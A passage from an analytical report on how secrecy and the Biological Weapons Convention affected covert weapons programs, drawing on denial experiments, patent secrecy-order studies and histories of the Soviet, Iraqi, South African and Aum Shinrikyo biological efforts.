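A violator who is caught can still deny everything. *Denying the Obvious* (Bloch and McManus 2024) tested whether denial helps when the evidence is public. In its three experiments, American respondents read that a foreign navy had attacked American oil tankers in the Persian Gulf and sunk two of them. All respondents saw evidence of who was responsible, but one group read that the accused country claimed responsibility and the other that it denied any involvement.

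The main experiment, with 954 people, used a scenario in which independent observers said the ships looked Iranian. Denial reduced support for escalation by nearly 14 points on a 100-point scale. Average support was 22% lower for an airstrike and 19% lower for war. Among 477 people given a scenario with Qatar, a friendlier country, as the suspect, the effect was about 50% larger.

The third experiment, with 492 people, again used an accusation against Iran but supported it with much stronger evidence, including eyewitnesses, satellite images and intelligence from several governments. The effect was less than a quarter of its size in the main experiment and did not reach the threshold for statistical significance that Bloch and McManus had set in advance. An earlier experiment by Pischedda and Cheon, about an explosion at a NATO base, had found no significant benefit from a Russian denial.

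Bloch and McManus also asked why denials worked. In the main experiment, doubt about who was responsible accounted for an estimated 32% of the denials' effect. Less concern about America's reputation accounted for 22%, and feeling less insulted for 10%. Doubt accounted for 60% when the suspect was Qatar. Even when the evidence was strongest, an Iranian denial made people less certain that Iran was responsible.

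A state that denies a covert weapons program can therefore expect to avoid some of the damage from a leak, especially if the evidence is thin. This fits Hagen's point that people may not believe a leak or act on it. It also suggests that the BWC's lack of verification makes exposure less damaging to violators, because inspectors could supply evidence strong enough to withstand a denial.

But the experiments measured only how much harm a country avoids by denying an attack instead of confessing to it. They did not measure the full harm of exposure, because every respondent read about an attack and an accusation. They also did not isolate the effect of a norm. A country that has sunk two tankers has good reason to avoid American retaliation whether or not it cares about disgrace, so it might deny the attack even if there were no norms.

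### Do American voters say anything about closed states?

None of these experiments sampled the leaders of a closed state, and the Soviet leadership did not need American votes. American respondents help to explain Soviet behaviour, if at all, only as part of the foreign audience that Moscow was deceiving. Voters influence how far a democracy will cooperate with a state caught breaking its promises. Allison and colleagues cite experimental evidence that learning about public opinion can change senior politicians' views on international issues.

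This connection is indirect and could fail in several places. Of the four studies, only Bloch and McManus's dealt with the conduct of a foreign state, and theirs concerned an attack on Americans. Voters can react only to what they learn, and in Carnegie and Carson's model, the government with the evidence may have reasons to keep it secret. Lower approval on a survey scale also need not lead to a sanction or a cancelled agreement. We therefore can't use a drop of 0.76 points to estimate what the Soviet Union stood to lose.

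Leaders of closed states also have audiences at home, but they have more control over what those audiences hear. After the poisoning of Alexei Navalny, Russian leaders denied that any attack had taken place, and Vladimir Putin publicly supported the norm against chemical weapons. Half of Russians doubted that the poisoning had happened, according to Blair and colleagues' summary. Exposure may therefore do less harm to an authoritarian government at home, where its denials are more effective. Putin and Assad both endorsed the norm, which suggests that they saw some benefit in doing so. But their statements are weak evidence about the effect of stigma alone, because Assad also had to worry about foreign military action.

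### Inventions under secrecy orders

Economists have better evidence on the effect of secrecy on research, because governments have sometimes imposed it on inventors. In July 1940 Congress allowed the American patent office to order that an invention be kept secret if disclosure might harm national defence, and inventors could not appeal. Congress stiffened the penalties a year later, so that inventors who disclosed their inventions despite an order risked two years in prison. By June 1945 the office had issued 11,182 orders, covering about one in 25 of the patents filed during the war. It cancelled nearly all of them in November 1945.

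Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used archival records to identify 8,475 of these applications, of which 6,353 had become patents by 1979. Officials had selected the important inventions for secrecy, and later patents cited them more than 1.5 times as often as typical patents from the same field and year. Because this selection would have biased a comparison of secret and open patents, Gross compared inventions that had spent different lengths of time in secrecy. A secrecy order added about two and a half years to the wait for a patent filed in 1940 or 1941, but made almost no difference by 1945.

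Inventions that spent longer in secrecy led to less later work. According to ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2019), a think tank's summary of an earlier version of the research, secret patents filed in 1945 received 15% more citations than secret patents filed in 1940. Patent examiners probably added most of these citations, so a citation shows that a later invention was closely related to an earlier one, but not that the later inventor had read about the earlier invention.

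Gross also compared firms' patenting before and after the war, using firms that had patented before 1940 and had received at least one secrecy order. Firms with a larger share of their wartime applications in a field under secrecy were more likely to stop patenting in that field, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. Gross thinks these firms cut back on research rather than continuing to invent and keeping the results as trade secrets, because the effect was strongest among small firms and a switch to trade secrets should have shown up more among large ones.

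Secrecy also kept products off the market. Gross searched catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for 572 word stems that had first appeared in the titles of wartime chemical patents. About 10% of the stems from patents that officials had never considered for secrecy appeared in the catalogues, but almost none of the stems from secret patents appeared in 1944 and 1946. The difference had disappeared by 1949. A violator has a similar problem with a weapon it cannot admit to owning.

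A second study avoids the peculiarities of a world war by examining peacetime secrecy orders, which the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 made possible. In *Do patents enable disclosure?*, de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024) identified 2,542 patents filed between 1982 and 2000 that had been under such an order. Because nobody can cite an invention that is still secret, they looked at the older patents on which the secret inventions had built, and tested whether these attracted fewer new inventions once a secrecy order had closed off one line of development.

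De Rassenfosse and colleagues compared 1,313 such patents with 3,176 similar ones whose successors stayed open. The two groups matched on technology, year, whether the owner was American, and the number of citations received up to the date of the order. While an order was in force, it reduced the rate of follow-on inventions by 40%. The rate stayed lower after the office lifted the order.

Matching cannot rule out every hidden difference between the groups. The counts also omit inventions that were still secret when the researchers collected their data, which could make the loss look larger than it was. But patenting fell by a similar amount among firms outside the defence industry, so secret military work is unlikely to explain all of the decline. The estimate is more useful here than Gross's comparison of citations because it compares secrecy with disclosure, whereas he compared long secrecy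 with short. De Rassenfosse and colleagues also say it is unclear why a temporary wartime policy should have affected citations decades later.

### Losing access to other people's work

Secrecy orders stop information from getting out, but scientists can also suffer when they lose access to other people's research. The First World War provides a test of this. From 1914, the war and then a boycott of scientists from Germany and its allies cut researchers off from each other's work. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) compared scientists who had relied on leading research from abroad with those who had relied on research from their own side. Those who lost access to the foreign work published less in the top journals and produced less research that led to Nobel Prize nominations.

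The boycott study comes closer to the experience of people inside a covert program, because it measures how isolation affected the scientists themselves. But the staff of a covert program usually have better access to outside knowledge than the boycotted scientists did, since they can still read open journals. They lose the chance to discuss their real work at conferences, ask an outside expert about a failed experiment, or have strangers check their results. The study cannot separate the effect of losing these contacts from the effect of losing access to papers.

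Williams (2013) studied a milder restriction. The company Celera sequenced many human genes before the public Human Genome Project did, and limited what others could do with the data until the public project had sequenced the same genes. Those genes later led to less research and fewer diagnostic tests than genes that had been public from the start. Celera sold access to its data, so this was a restriction on use more than a secret. The study still shows that a temporary barrier can have lasting effects, as de Rassenfosse and colleagues found for secrecy orders. But it offers little evidence about Celera's own scientists, who had the data all along.

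### From outsiders to insiders

Most of these results show losses to outsiders, but the argument about norms is that hiding work harms the program that does it. When the patent office keeps an invention secret, competitors and later inventors can't build on it, but the original inventor still knows how it works. A 40% fall in other people's inventions could even help a military program if those people work for its rivals.

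Gross's results on firms bear more directly on insiders, and they are mixed. The firms that left a field were mainly those without contracts from the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the agency that organized American wartime research. Firms with contracts had a government customer and seem to have been largely unaffected. In a covert state program the government pays for the work, so the lost sales that probably drove other firms away would matter much less. Individual scientists may react more like firms without contracts, since they can't publish secret work or build a public reputation on it. That would help explain why covert programs struggle to recruit able people, but Gross's data don't cover individual scientists' careers.

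Compartmentation makes the findings about outsiders more relevant, because in a program as divided as the Soviet one, a scientist in one institute is an outsider to another's results. If half of the improvements to an institute's discoveries would normally come from other institutes, and barriers between them reduce these by 40%, the program would lose 20% of its improvements. In the leak illustration, barriers that made each employee ten times less likely to expose the program justified a 60% loss of productivity, so a sensible manager would accept this loss.

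The 40% figure may be too high or too low for this purpose. A program's directors can see across the barriers and pass on an important result, which no one could lawfully do for rival firms. On the other hand, de Rassenfosse and colleagues reported in an earlier version of their study that secrecy orders had a particularly strong effect on distant inventors. People nearby may have picked up useful knowledge through informal contact, which a covert program tries hard to prevent. Secrecy orders lasted only 4.1 years on average, whereas the Soviet program violated the BWC for about two decades. If losses grow with time, as Gross's comparison suggests, a long program could lose considerably more.

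No study here compares two teams with the same task, staff and budget, one working openly and the other behind internal barriers. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, would have been the closest case in Gross's data, but he excluded its patents because they stayed secret much longer and differed from the rest.

The patent studies are also limited as evidence about norms, because the secrecy they measure is closer to that of a classified program than a covert one. Anyone could know that the patent office issued secrecy orders, and a firm under one did not have to pretend that it made something else. The studies are good evidence that restricting information slows research, but they do not measure the added burden of cover stories, denials and hiring only people who will keep quiet.

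## The Soviet biological weapons program: evidence from archives and interviews

The patent studies mostly measured how secrecy affects people outside a project. We can learn more about its effects on insiders from the Soviet biological weapons program, because tens of thousands of people worked there behind internal barriers and some have since described it. Most of the evidence has to come from their memories. According to Zilinskas, Russia still keeps all the contemporary documents on the offensive program classified, and the officers who ran it have spoken only to deny that it existed or that it was offensive.

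### How researchers learned about the program

Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas spent about a decade on their 2012 history of the program. They interviewed about a dozen of the program's former scientists and dozens of other people, and drew on scientists' autobiographies and the work of Russian reporters. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary of the book, they learned far more from these sources than from declassified official records. Most of their witnesses came from Biopreparat, the nominally civilian arm, and had learned part of what they knew about the military side from conversations with military colleagues during work or leisure. Some information evidently crossed the program's internal barriers, but the account of the military side is largely second-hand.

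For her oral history of the Soviet and American programs, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley interviewed former scientists, technicians, managers and administrators in the United States, Russia and Kazakhstan between 2008 and 2012. Vogel's *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development* is a narrower case study of one former production plant in Kazakhstan. The introduction to Eden and colleagues' roundtable describes Vogel as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's closest collaborator, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

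A third set of interviews gives a somewhat different account. *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* (Smithson, 2025) draws on visits to 16 Soviet facilities and conversations with more than 100 of the program's scientists.

These witnesses were often recalling events from decades earlier, and they had reasons to distort their accounts. A defector may exaggerate what the program could do, and a scientist who stayed may prefer to remember that nothing worked. The sites studied could also be unrepresentative. *Former Soviet Biological Weapons Facilities in Kazakhstan* (Bozheyeva, Kunakbayev and Yeleukenov, 1999) points out that Kazakhstan's plants played a key role, but Russia's military institutes remain closed to outsiders and may have worked differently.

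### A weapons program inside a civilian industry

According to Smithson, the order to expand the program came in 1971. A council under the Academy of Sciences began supervising the work in 1972, and in 1973 the Communist Party's Central Committee and the Council of Ministers created Biopreparat by joint decree to carry it out.

Officially, Biopreparat was a production association under the ministry for the medical and microbiological industries. Many of its sites made veterinary and pharmaceutical products, some for export. But the defence ministry's 15th Directorate funded and supervised Biopreparat and supplied most of its staff. Officials referred to the weapons work as "special problems".

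The program also deceived its own recruits. Graduates of the best universities accepted what looked like ordinary research jobs on viruses or bacteria. They found it odd that their superiors told them not to talk to scientists in neighbouring laboratories, and they noticed unusual security around nearby buildings. One scientist vomited within minutes of learning that the job was part of a secret weapons program.

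According to Smithson, the program had four levels of clearance. Newcomers knew only about their own research. At the second level, officials told scientists that the work would help defend the country against an aggressive American program. At the third level, scientists learned that the work was offensive, and at the fourth they heard about particular weapons and some of the connections between projects. Few people knew everything that went on even in their own institute.

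Many of the scientists lived in remote closed cities that did not appear on Soviet maps, and only a handful of the most trusted could travel abroad. State censors reviewed everything before publication, the KGB spied on the staff, and the justice ministry had special courts, judges and lawyers for the program's legal affairs. Top scientists received good pay and access to well-stocked Party shops. Many objected to the work in private but believed they could not safely quit.

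This system kept senior insiders silent until 1989, when the first high-level defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, reached Britain. Kanatjan Alibekov, later known as Ken Alibek, defected in 1992. He was the colonel who had brought the foreign ministry the false reply to the American and British protest. He had been deputy director of Biopreparat and was one of the few people with access to information about the whole program.

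Grimes's leak rates suggest how much the clearances may have helped. Smithson puts the program's staff at about 65,000. If the staff averaged half that number from 1973 to 1989 and everyone knew the secret, Grimes's lowest rate implies an 88% chance of at least one leak. If only 5,000 people (an invented figure) understood what the work was for, the chance falls to 28%. The clearances could therefore explain much of the silence, and the lack of a free press probably explains some of the rest.

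Some of this secrecy predated the BWC. In 1933 the Soviet secret police set up a laboratory for dangerous diseases in a former monastery, where the staff lived and needed special permission to leave the grounds. The military institute at Sverdlovsk opened in 1949 under the cover story that it studied military hygiene, but Zilinskas writes that the building contained development laboratories and production equipment. The main change after 1972 was the scale of the deception, since a whole civilian industry now served as a front.

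The cover was also partly true. Soviet biology was far behind because Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics, had won the support of Stalin and Khrushchev with doctored data. The state suppressed the teaching of genetics until 1964. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov later persuaded Soviet leaders that modern biotechnology had military uses, and Zilinskas says Soviet biologists played "the military card" to bring genetic engineering into Soviet science. *Opening up the secret city of Stepnogorsk* (2010) likewise says that the civilian network's official purpose was to make up for weaknesses in molecular biology and genetics. (It also says that the façade lasted almost 30 years, which is hard to reconcile with the 19 years between Biopreparat's creation and Yeltsin's admission.) A front that makes medicines and trains biologists is less of a burden than one that exists only for show.

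### How barriers between people become failures

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's theory is about where know-how resides and how it moves. Some is in documents, but much is tacit. Following the sociologist Harry Collins, she divides tacit knowledge into two kinds. People could put the first kind into words, but usually do so only when they work together and discover what the other person is missing. The second kind consists of skills too habitual or complex to explain, which a newcomer learns by working alongside an expert for a long time. Large projects also have communal knowledge, which is spread across a team so that no member holds all of it. It can disappear when the team breaks up, even if every document survives.

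Experts tend to underestimate how much specialized knowledge they have. On the podcast Hear This Idea, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley recalls asking a former Soviet weapons scientist whether a terrorist group could make a biological weapon. He said it would be easy. She asked him to go through the process, and at each stage he thought of something else the group would need to know. By the end he had decided it was not so simple.

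If she is right about how know-how moves, a program needs its people to work near each other, transfer between sites, trust their colleagues and report failures to their managers. A covert program restricts all of these, although it can restrict some more than others.

Secrecy did the most damage to contact between sites. Soviet authorities avoided creating direct links between institutes so that no one would learn much about the program as a whole. According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's 2014 book, this caused serious trouble when a production site tried to repeat a laboratory's results on a larger scale, because the people who had done the original work could not easily help. In Eden and colleagues' roundtable, she adds that advances at the more innovative facilities did not spread and that the program wasted enormous resources. Teams that could not learn of each other's solutions would naturally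 have duplicated work, although nobody seems to have measured how much.

Managers could make exceptions when they saw a need. Scientist Kavita Berger's 2015 review for the Arms Control Association, *Playing Offense and Defense on Biological Weapons*, notes that the authorities sometimes let a small group of specialists help another site. One former director told Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that he had shielded his facility from political pressure and encouraged his scientists to solve problems together and even communicate with foreigners.

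The virology institute Vector, founded in the 1970s, benefited from such an exception. Its first staff included leading virologists from Novosibirsk who had never worked on weapons. They acquired the necessary skills in about five years, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says they learned so quickly because weapons scientists from another Soviet facility trained them. The American veterans who told her they had needed two decades had started with no one to learn from. Vector is good evidence that tacit knowledge matters, but it also shows that a covert program can pass such knowledge on when its leaders permit it.

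Vogel concludes from her case study that money, recipes, equipment and infrastructure are not enough to make a militarily useful biological weapon, because some of the necessary skills lie in the experience of people who have done it. This would be true in an open program too. Secrecy matters to the extent that it keeps experienced people away from those who need their help.

Secrecy also made faked results harder to detect. Former Soviet scientists told Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that they or their colleagues had falsified or invented data to avoid punishment for slow progress, and others said they had followed instructions they knew to be unrealistic. Few people inside the program were allowed to see a surprising result, so it was less likely that a rival laboratory would try to repeat it and fail, as might happen in open science. But secrecy was probably not the main reason for the faking. Smithson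 describes how workers throughout the Soviet economy falsified production records to meet the targets in five-year plans.

The evidence that secrecy cut scientists off from military planners is weaker. Biopreparat's managers did lack clearance for high-level decisions, but the program's top officials had close ties to the armed forces. Smithson reports that in 1989 Alibek and the general in charge of the 15th Directorate revised the list of agents the military intended to use in different kinds of attack. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's own comparison of Soviet and American facilities also counts against the claim. She argues that a weapons program needs a "heterogeneous engineer", a manager who keeps political and military leaders informed and committed. According to Berger's review for the Arms Control Association, she found that Soviet facilities often had such managers and American ones often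 did not.

### What the program achieved

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley estimates that the Soviet Union spent about $35 billion on biological weapons over 60 years. Its scientists loaded several well-known agents into a variety of bombs. The main goal of the last two decades was to develop engineered pathogens, but she concludes that this work never got beyond the exploratory stage.

Smithson credits the program with more, reporting that it turned some engineered strains into weapons and that more novel strains had passed laboratory tests by 1991, when the Soviet economy collapsed and funding cuts halted the work. Western scientists who visited Biopreparat's laboratories disapproved of the program but marvelled at what its staff had done with mediocre equipment.

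The two accounts are partly compatible. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's standard for success is roughly a weapon that works in the field, and by that standard a successful laboratory test is still exploratory work. But the accounts conflict over whether any engineered strain was made into a weapon. Smithson relies heavily on Alibek and other former insiders for these claims, and at least one of Alibek's best-known claims has not held up well. Following Alibek, Smithson describes a 1988 decision to deliver biological agents with the SS-18, a large intercontinental missile. That decision may well have been made, but Leitenberg and Zilinskas found that no such delivery system was ever completed or tested, according to the Federation of American Scientists' summary.

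Quantities are similarly disputed. The introduction to Eden and colleagues' roundtable repeats a 1998 newspaper report, based on a defector's account, that the Soviet Union had produced hundreds of tons of one agent. The CIA and the American defence department thought that Alibek had exaggerated how much the program made or could make each year. Yet American officials who later gained access to the plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan found an astonishing capacity. Smithson estimates that a single building there could have produced 300 metric tons in ten months. The evidence is therefore much better for large reserve capacity than for large stocks.

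The figures for the program's size are also uncertain. Smithson divides the 65,000 staff into about 30,000 in Biopreparat, 15,000 under the 15th Directorate and 10,000 in agricultural work, which leaves 10,000 for the academies and other ministries. These numbers come largely from Alibek's memoir. Smithson gives a total of 40 to 50 facilities, but her counts for each ministry add up to about 75, so the total probably excludes institutes that did only a little weapons research.

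The $35 billion total is harder to check. It implies an average of about $580 million a year, whereas the five-year plan that Gorbachev approved in 1987 was worth about $1 billion, or $200 million a year. The plan may have covered only new projects, and converting Soviet spending into dollars involves a good deal of guesswork. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's conclusion that the program was very inefficient would probably hold even if the total were badly wrong, but the total is too uncertain to give a precise cost for each weapon.

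### The American program also disappointed

The American program cost about $700 million over 27 years, by Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's figures. It produced a small arsenal of bombs with about half a dozen agents, and no missiles to deliver them. The United States had not yet ratified the Geneva Protocol, so preparing these weapons did not violate a treaty. The program's scientists could discuss their work with colleagues at other military institutions, in allied countries, in universities and in private companies. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley attributes this freedom to the lack of any prohibition on the weapons themselves at the time.

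The freedom did not make the program a success. It had no unified management, went through several reorganizations and never had high priority. Scientists and officials communicated badly, and military leaders disagreed about what biological weapons were for. The program also had some of the same trouble with tacit knowledge. In a roundtable review, Philip Egert, a researcher at Virginia Tech, mentions long delays and repeated failures when either country moved development or production to a new place or team. In the early 2000s, American nuclear weapons laboratories had difficulty remaking a foam for missile warheads because the people who knew how had retired. These problems arose even though neither program had a forbidden purpose to hide.

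The Soviet program appears to have achieved much less for its money than the American one. It cost 50 times as much in total and more than 20 times as much per year, but Leitenberg's figure of 13 tested agents is only about twice the American number. The comparison is crude, because much of the Soviet money went into factories that could have made far more than the United States ever could, and the totals cover different decades. Still, the two programs seem to have failed for different reasons. The American one lacked steady support, while the Soviet one had plenty of money and political backing after 1972 but used them badly. Secrecy could therefore explain more of the Soviet failure than of the American one.

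Alexander Montgomery, who reviewed Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book for the roundtable, wanted a table comparing all the programs on each of her factors. She replied that the factors interact in complex ways, so a table could oversimplify her argument.

### How much of the shortfall came from the norm?

We can narrow the answer down by checking whether each Soviet problem also occurred where nobody had a banned weapons program to hide. The last column below is a judgement based on these comparisons, not a measurement.

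| Soviet problem | Did it occur without a banned program? | Likely effect of the norm |
|---|---|---|
| False explanations for recruits and a civilian front | Partly: the Sverdlovsk institute had a cover story by 1949 | Large |
| Little contact between institutes | Much less in the American program | Moderate or large |
| Know-how lost when work moved | Yes, in the American program | Some |
| Faked results | Yes, throughout the Soviet economy | Small |
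| Shortage of trained geneticists | Yes, throughout Soviet biology | None |
| Engineered weapons unfinished in 1991 | Unclear: the American program ended before genetic engineering | Unknown |

The second row is the most important for the argument and the hardest to interpret. American scientists could talk to each other and Soviet scientists mostly could not, but the two countries differed in many ways besides whether a treaty banned their programs. The Soviet state also restricted contact between people doing many kinds of work that no treaty prohibited. A secret but lawful Soviet program in the 1970s would still have had closed cities, censors and KGB officers. It might have been able to drop the false explanations and let more of its institutes know about each other, though we can only guess how many.

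The program before 1972 is the closest such case, but it gives the argument little support. Zilinskas reports that the program made no significant advances in the late 1960s. Igor Domaradskij, one of its scientists, claimed that it was so unproductive that military commanders considered ending it. Zilinskas suggests this was because Lysenko had damaged biology and because the generals believed nuclear weapons had made biological ones unimportant. After 1972 the program was illegal and more deeply hidden, but it achieved more. The money and staff that came with its expansion outweighed any way the extra secrecy hindered it.

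Technical difficulty could explain much of what the program did not achieve. Genetic engineering was a new technology in 1973, and few Soviet microbiologists understood it. The program had about 18 years before the money ran out, less time than the American veterans said they had needed to understand natural agents. An open program with the same start might also have achieved little by 1991.

In the roundtable, Jacques Hymans asks how the Soviet program accomplished anything if it was organized as badly as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says. The book credits the country's long history of research in the relevant fields, but Hymans asks how such a mismanaged program could have drawn on it. He suggests that the program's size and fragmentation may have helped by giving scientists more freedom from Moscow.

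Ben Ouagrham-Gormley rejects this, citing the purges and the later presence of the KGB and the Party in every facility. She credits the successes to particular directors and politicians who found ways around the system. But her explanation partly supports his point, since a director can only protect his staff if his superiors do not see everything he does. Outside the program, directors of physics and chemistry institutes in Lysenko's time similarly hired geneticists under false pretences, which allowed genetics research to continue. Joseph and Poznansky's model, in which managers remain ignorant of research they might have stopped, describes this sort of benefit. Secrecy between colleagues and secrecy from superiors can have opposite effects, and the Soviet program had both.

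Montgomery also wonders how a program with so many problems produced anything useful, and he concludes that it is a poor test of whether genetic engineering can produce new weapons. It is also a poor test of how much secrecy hinders a weapons program, because secrecy was only one of the Soviet program's many problems.

Still, the interviews show people inside a covert program failing to get help that existed elsewhere in it, because their leaders had deliberately blocked the contact. The experiments and patent studies could not show this. The interviews do not show how much this weakened the program, or how much of that contact the leaders would have allowed if the weapons had been legal.

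### Did the treaty help Moscow?

Critics can argue that the BWC helped the Soviet program more than it hurt it. The United States gave up its biological weapons and complied with the treaty, while the Soviet Union kept working on them in secret. Yuri Kalinin, Biopreparat's director, described biological weapons as a surprise advantage that cost very little compared with other arms. The Soviet Union was also one of the treaty's three depositary states, the governments that hold its official documents. Berger notes in her review for the Arms Control Association that this role could have signalled a commitment to comply. That signal might have made other governments less vigilant.

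But the sequence of events does not fit this argument well. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, more than two years before anyone signed the treaty, and the Soviet decree to expand came in 1971. The Soviet Union would therefore have been the only superpower pursuing biological weapons even if the negotiations had failed. Nixon's decision drew on a CIA assessment that the Soviet military was sceptical about biological weapons and that political considerations would weigh heavily against using them first. Smithson considers this assessment badly wrong. If she is right, American officials had misjudged Moscow before there was a treaty to reassure them.

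Soviet leaders may also have thought they were keeping up with a rival that was cheating too, rather than gaining an advantage. In the late 1960s the American government ran a deception campaign that falsely implied it had a clandestine biological weapons program. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call this "a horrendous mistake" because it may have strengthened a Soviet belief that the Americans never stopped. That belief would have been difficult to correct, since the treaty gave Soviet officials no right to inspect American laboratories.

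It is also hard to show that the treaty made anyone complacent. American intelligence on the Soviet program was meagre in the 1970s, according to the Federation of American Scientists' summary, but it had been meagre before 1972 too. The political scientist Frank Smith argues that the American government knew of the program throughout the Cold War. He blames weak American defences on the army's decision to assign biological defence to its Chemical Corps, whose expertise was in the wrong field. Berger doubts that the government knew so much, because few details emerged before the first defection in 1989. Neither shows that officials neglected defences because they trusted the treaty.

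The Soviet program benefited from American openness in one respect. The United States declassified many documents from its own program in the 1970s, after ending it, and Leitenberg and Zilinskas found that one Soviet munition closely resembled an American design. A covert program can thus regain some of what it loses through secrecy by borrowing from people who work in the open.

### The Sverdlovsk leak

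Concealment most clearly harmed people who had nothing to do with the program. In April 1979, workers at the military institute in Sverdlovsk failed to replace a filter, and anthrax escaped into the air and killed dozens of people downwind.

Ten days later, according to an American intelligence assessment that Smithson cites, a district epidemiologist told hospital doctors that contaminated meat had caused the outbreak. Local doctors had already seen symptoms that did not fit this explanation. The authorities moved the patients to an empty military hospital and ordered residents to be vaccinated, but they gave doctors no explanation during the first days and then a false one. Knowing that people had inhaled the bacteria could have changed whom doctors looked for and how they treated them. Withholding this information probably led to deaths, although no reliable estimate of how many seems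 to exist.

In 1937, a Soviet weapons scientist brought plague to Moscow. Local health authorities acted quickly and stopped it from spreading, and the Kremlin then ordered the institute to move far from the capital. The case is not closely comparable to the 1979 outbreak in Sverdlovsk, because plague can pass from person to person and the first patient was a known scientist. But no treaty prohibited the Soviet Union from having biological weapons in 1937, whereas by 1979 telling the doctors what had happened would have meant admitting a treaty violation.

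Even so, the treaty was only one reason for the lie. The Soviet state would have been reluctant to admit that a military plant had killed civilians in a large city, whatever the plant was making. Secret work was also dangerous before the BWC entered into force. Several people died in a smallpox outbreak in the Kazakh port of Aralsk that followed an open-air weapons test, which Smithson dates to July 1971 and Zilinskas to 1972.

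The accident also set the program back. The authorities closed the production plant in Sverdlovsk and moved its work to Stepnogorsk, where, according to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, staff completed the production process only in the early 1980s. But the program continued, although news of the accident reached the West within a year. The American assessment, dated March 1980, drew on four Soviet informants, including a physician. Other experts questioned the evidence, and the debate continued into the early 1980s. As Hagen's criticism of Grimes would suggest, the informants' accounts were not convincing enough to force Moscow to stop.

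## Smaller covert programs and the deniable use of banned weapons

The Soviet program had money and political backing that few violators could match. Secrecy may do more damage to a small program, which has no spare institutes and may lose its only expert in a field. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book examines three small biological programs, run by Iraq, by South Africa under the code name Project Coast, and by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. All three violators also worked on chemical weapons, which helps separate the effect of secrecy from the difficulty of biology.

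### Three programs compared

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley estimates that Iraq spent over $80 million in the last five years of its 20-year biological weapons program, but its bombs would have destroyed most of the agent they carried. South Africa spent over $30 million in 12 years and produced only poisons for assassination. Aum spent about $10 million in six years and failed at every stage. The table combines her spending estimates with the findings of later investigations.

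| | Iraq | Project Coast | Aum Shinrikyo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological work | 1974–78 and 1985–91 | 1983–91 at the main laboratory | 1990–95, with gaps |
| Staff | About 100 | Total unclear; the chemical company began with 25 | A few cult members |
| Money | Over $80 million in five years | Over $30 million | About $10 million |
| Recruitment | Loyalists replaced professional scientists | Personal contacts and security clearance | From inside the cult |
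| Outside help lost | Foreign builders and some equipment | Open discussion of the work | Experts who were not members |
| Result | About 180 crude bombs and warheads, never used | Poisons for murder, no large stockpile | No known casualties |

Iraq's declarations to UN inspectors indicate that it went from a fresh start to filled weapons in about six years, faster than the figure of 20 years suggests. A first attempt had collapsed by 1978, and serious work resumed only in 1985. Iraq said it had filled about 180 bombs and missile warheads by the Gulf War of January 1991. The weapons were poor, and the inspectors could never confirm the exact number.

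Iraq chose its staff badly. In Eden and colleagues' roundtable, Hymans says that Iraq began with a reasonably strong scientific base and then replaced its professionals with loyal members of the ruling Ba'ath Party. Those who stayed often had the wrong specialty. On the podcast Hear This Idea, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley mentions a cancer expert.

An audit put the total cost of South Africa's main biological laboratory at 98.4 million rand, according to Gould's *South Africa's chemical and biological warfare programme 1981–1995* (2005). That was roughly $35 million to $50 million at the exchange rates of the time, which is consistent with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's figure. But the total includes what the army paid when it privatized the laboratory, so not all of it was spent on research.

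The most detailed study of Aum is *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011) by Richard Danzig and colleagues, who interviewed imprisoned members of the cult. They describe a biological effort that a few people ran in bursts, under a leader whose authority made projects easy to start and hard to assess honestly. In 1993 the cult sprayed anthrax from a building in Tokyo, but the strain was harmless and the neighbours complained only of the smell. The cult also lost tacit knowledge when it moved its operations from Tokyo to Mount Fuji to avoid attention, according to Egert's review in the roundtable.

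Secrecy alone cannot explain why Aum's biologists failed, because its chemists worked for the same leader, had to hide from the same police, and still made enough sarin, a nerve agent, to kill about 20 people in two attacks in 1994 and 1995. Danzig and colleagues conclude that chemical weapons were more accessible to the cult, whose leading chemist was also better trained for his task than its leading biologist.

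### Iraq's chemical and biological weapons

Iraq shows a similar gap on a far larger scale. It used chemical weapons against Iranian troops from 1983 and later against its own Kurdish citizens. It told inspectors that it had made nearly 4,000 tonnes of chemical agents and used more than 100,000 chemical munitions. An attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja in March 1988 killed several thousand people. UN investigators confirmed in 1984 that someone was using chemical weapons against Iran, but the Security Council did not name Iraq until 1986 and never imposed sanctions for the attacks.

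Iraq hid its biological program much more carefully. It denied having an offensive program until July 1995, four years after inspections began. It admitted to filling weapons only that August, after Hussein Kamel defected. Kamel, President Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, had overseen the work.

A stronger stigma against biological weapons could explain this difference. The law may have mattered too, although less than in the Soviet case. Iraq had signed the BWC in 1972 but ratified it only in 1991, when the Security Council required it to. No treaty at the time banned states from owning chemical weapons.

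The extra secrecy caused practical difficulties. West German and other foreign companies helped to build Iraq's main chemical weapons complex, which supposedly made pesticides. But Iraq relied on its own builders for its main biological production plant, and an order for Swiss equipment failed because the supplier could not get an export licence.

But the two programs differed in other ways that probably mattered more. The chemical program started several years earlier, and the army, facing mass Iranian attacks, wanted chemical weapons immediately. The war ended in August 1988, before the biological plant had begun large-scale production. Biological weapons were also harder to make, as Aum's experience suggests. The comparison is consistent with the claim that secrecy held the biological program back, but a rushed program in a difficult field might have done no better in the open.

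### Project Coast

The evidence that a norm shaped the program is more direct for South Africa. Chandré Gould investigated Project Coast for the country's Truth and Reconciliation Commission and interviewed many of its scientists. She concludes that officials took the BWC, which South Africa had ratified in 1975, into account when they set up the program in 1981. The treaty influenced how they organized the work, because they wanted to avoid detection at home and abroad. The army worked through front companies, with Roodeplaat Research Laboratories doing the biological research and Delta G Scientific doing the chemical research.

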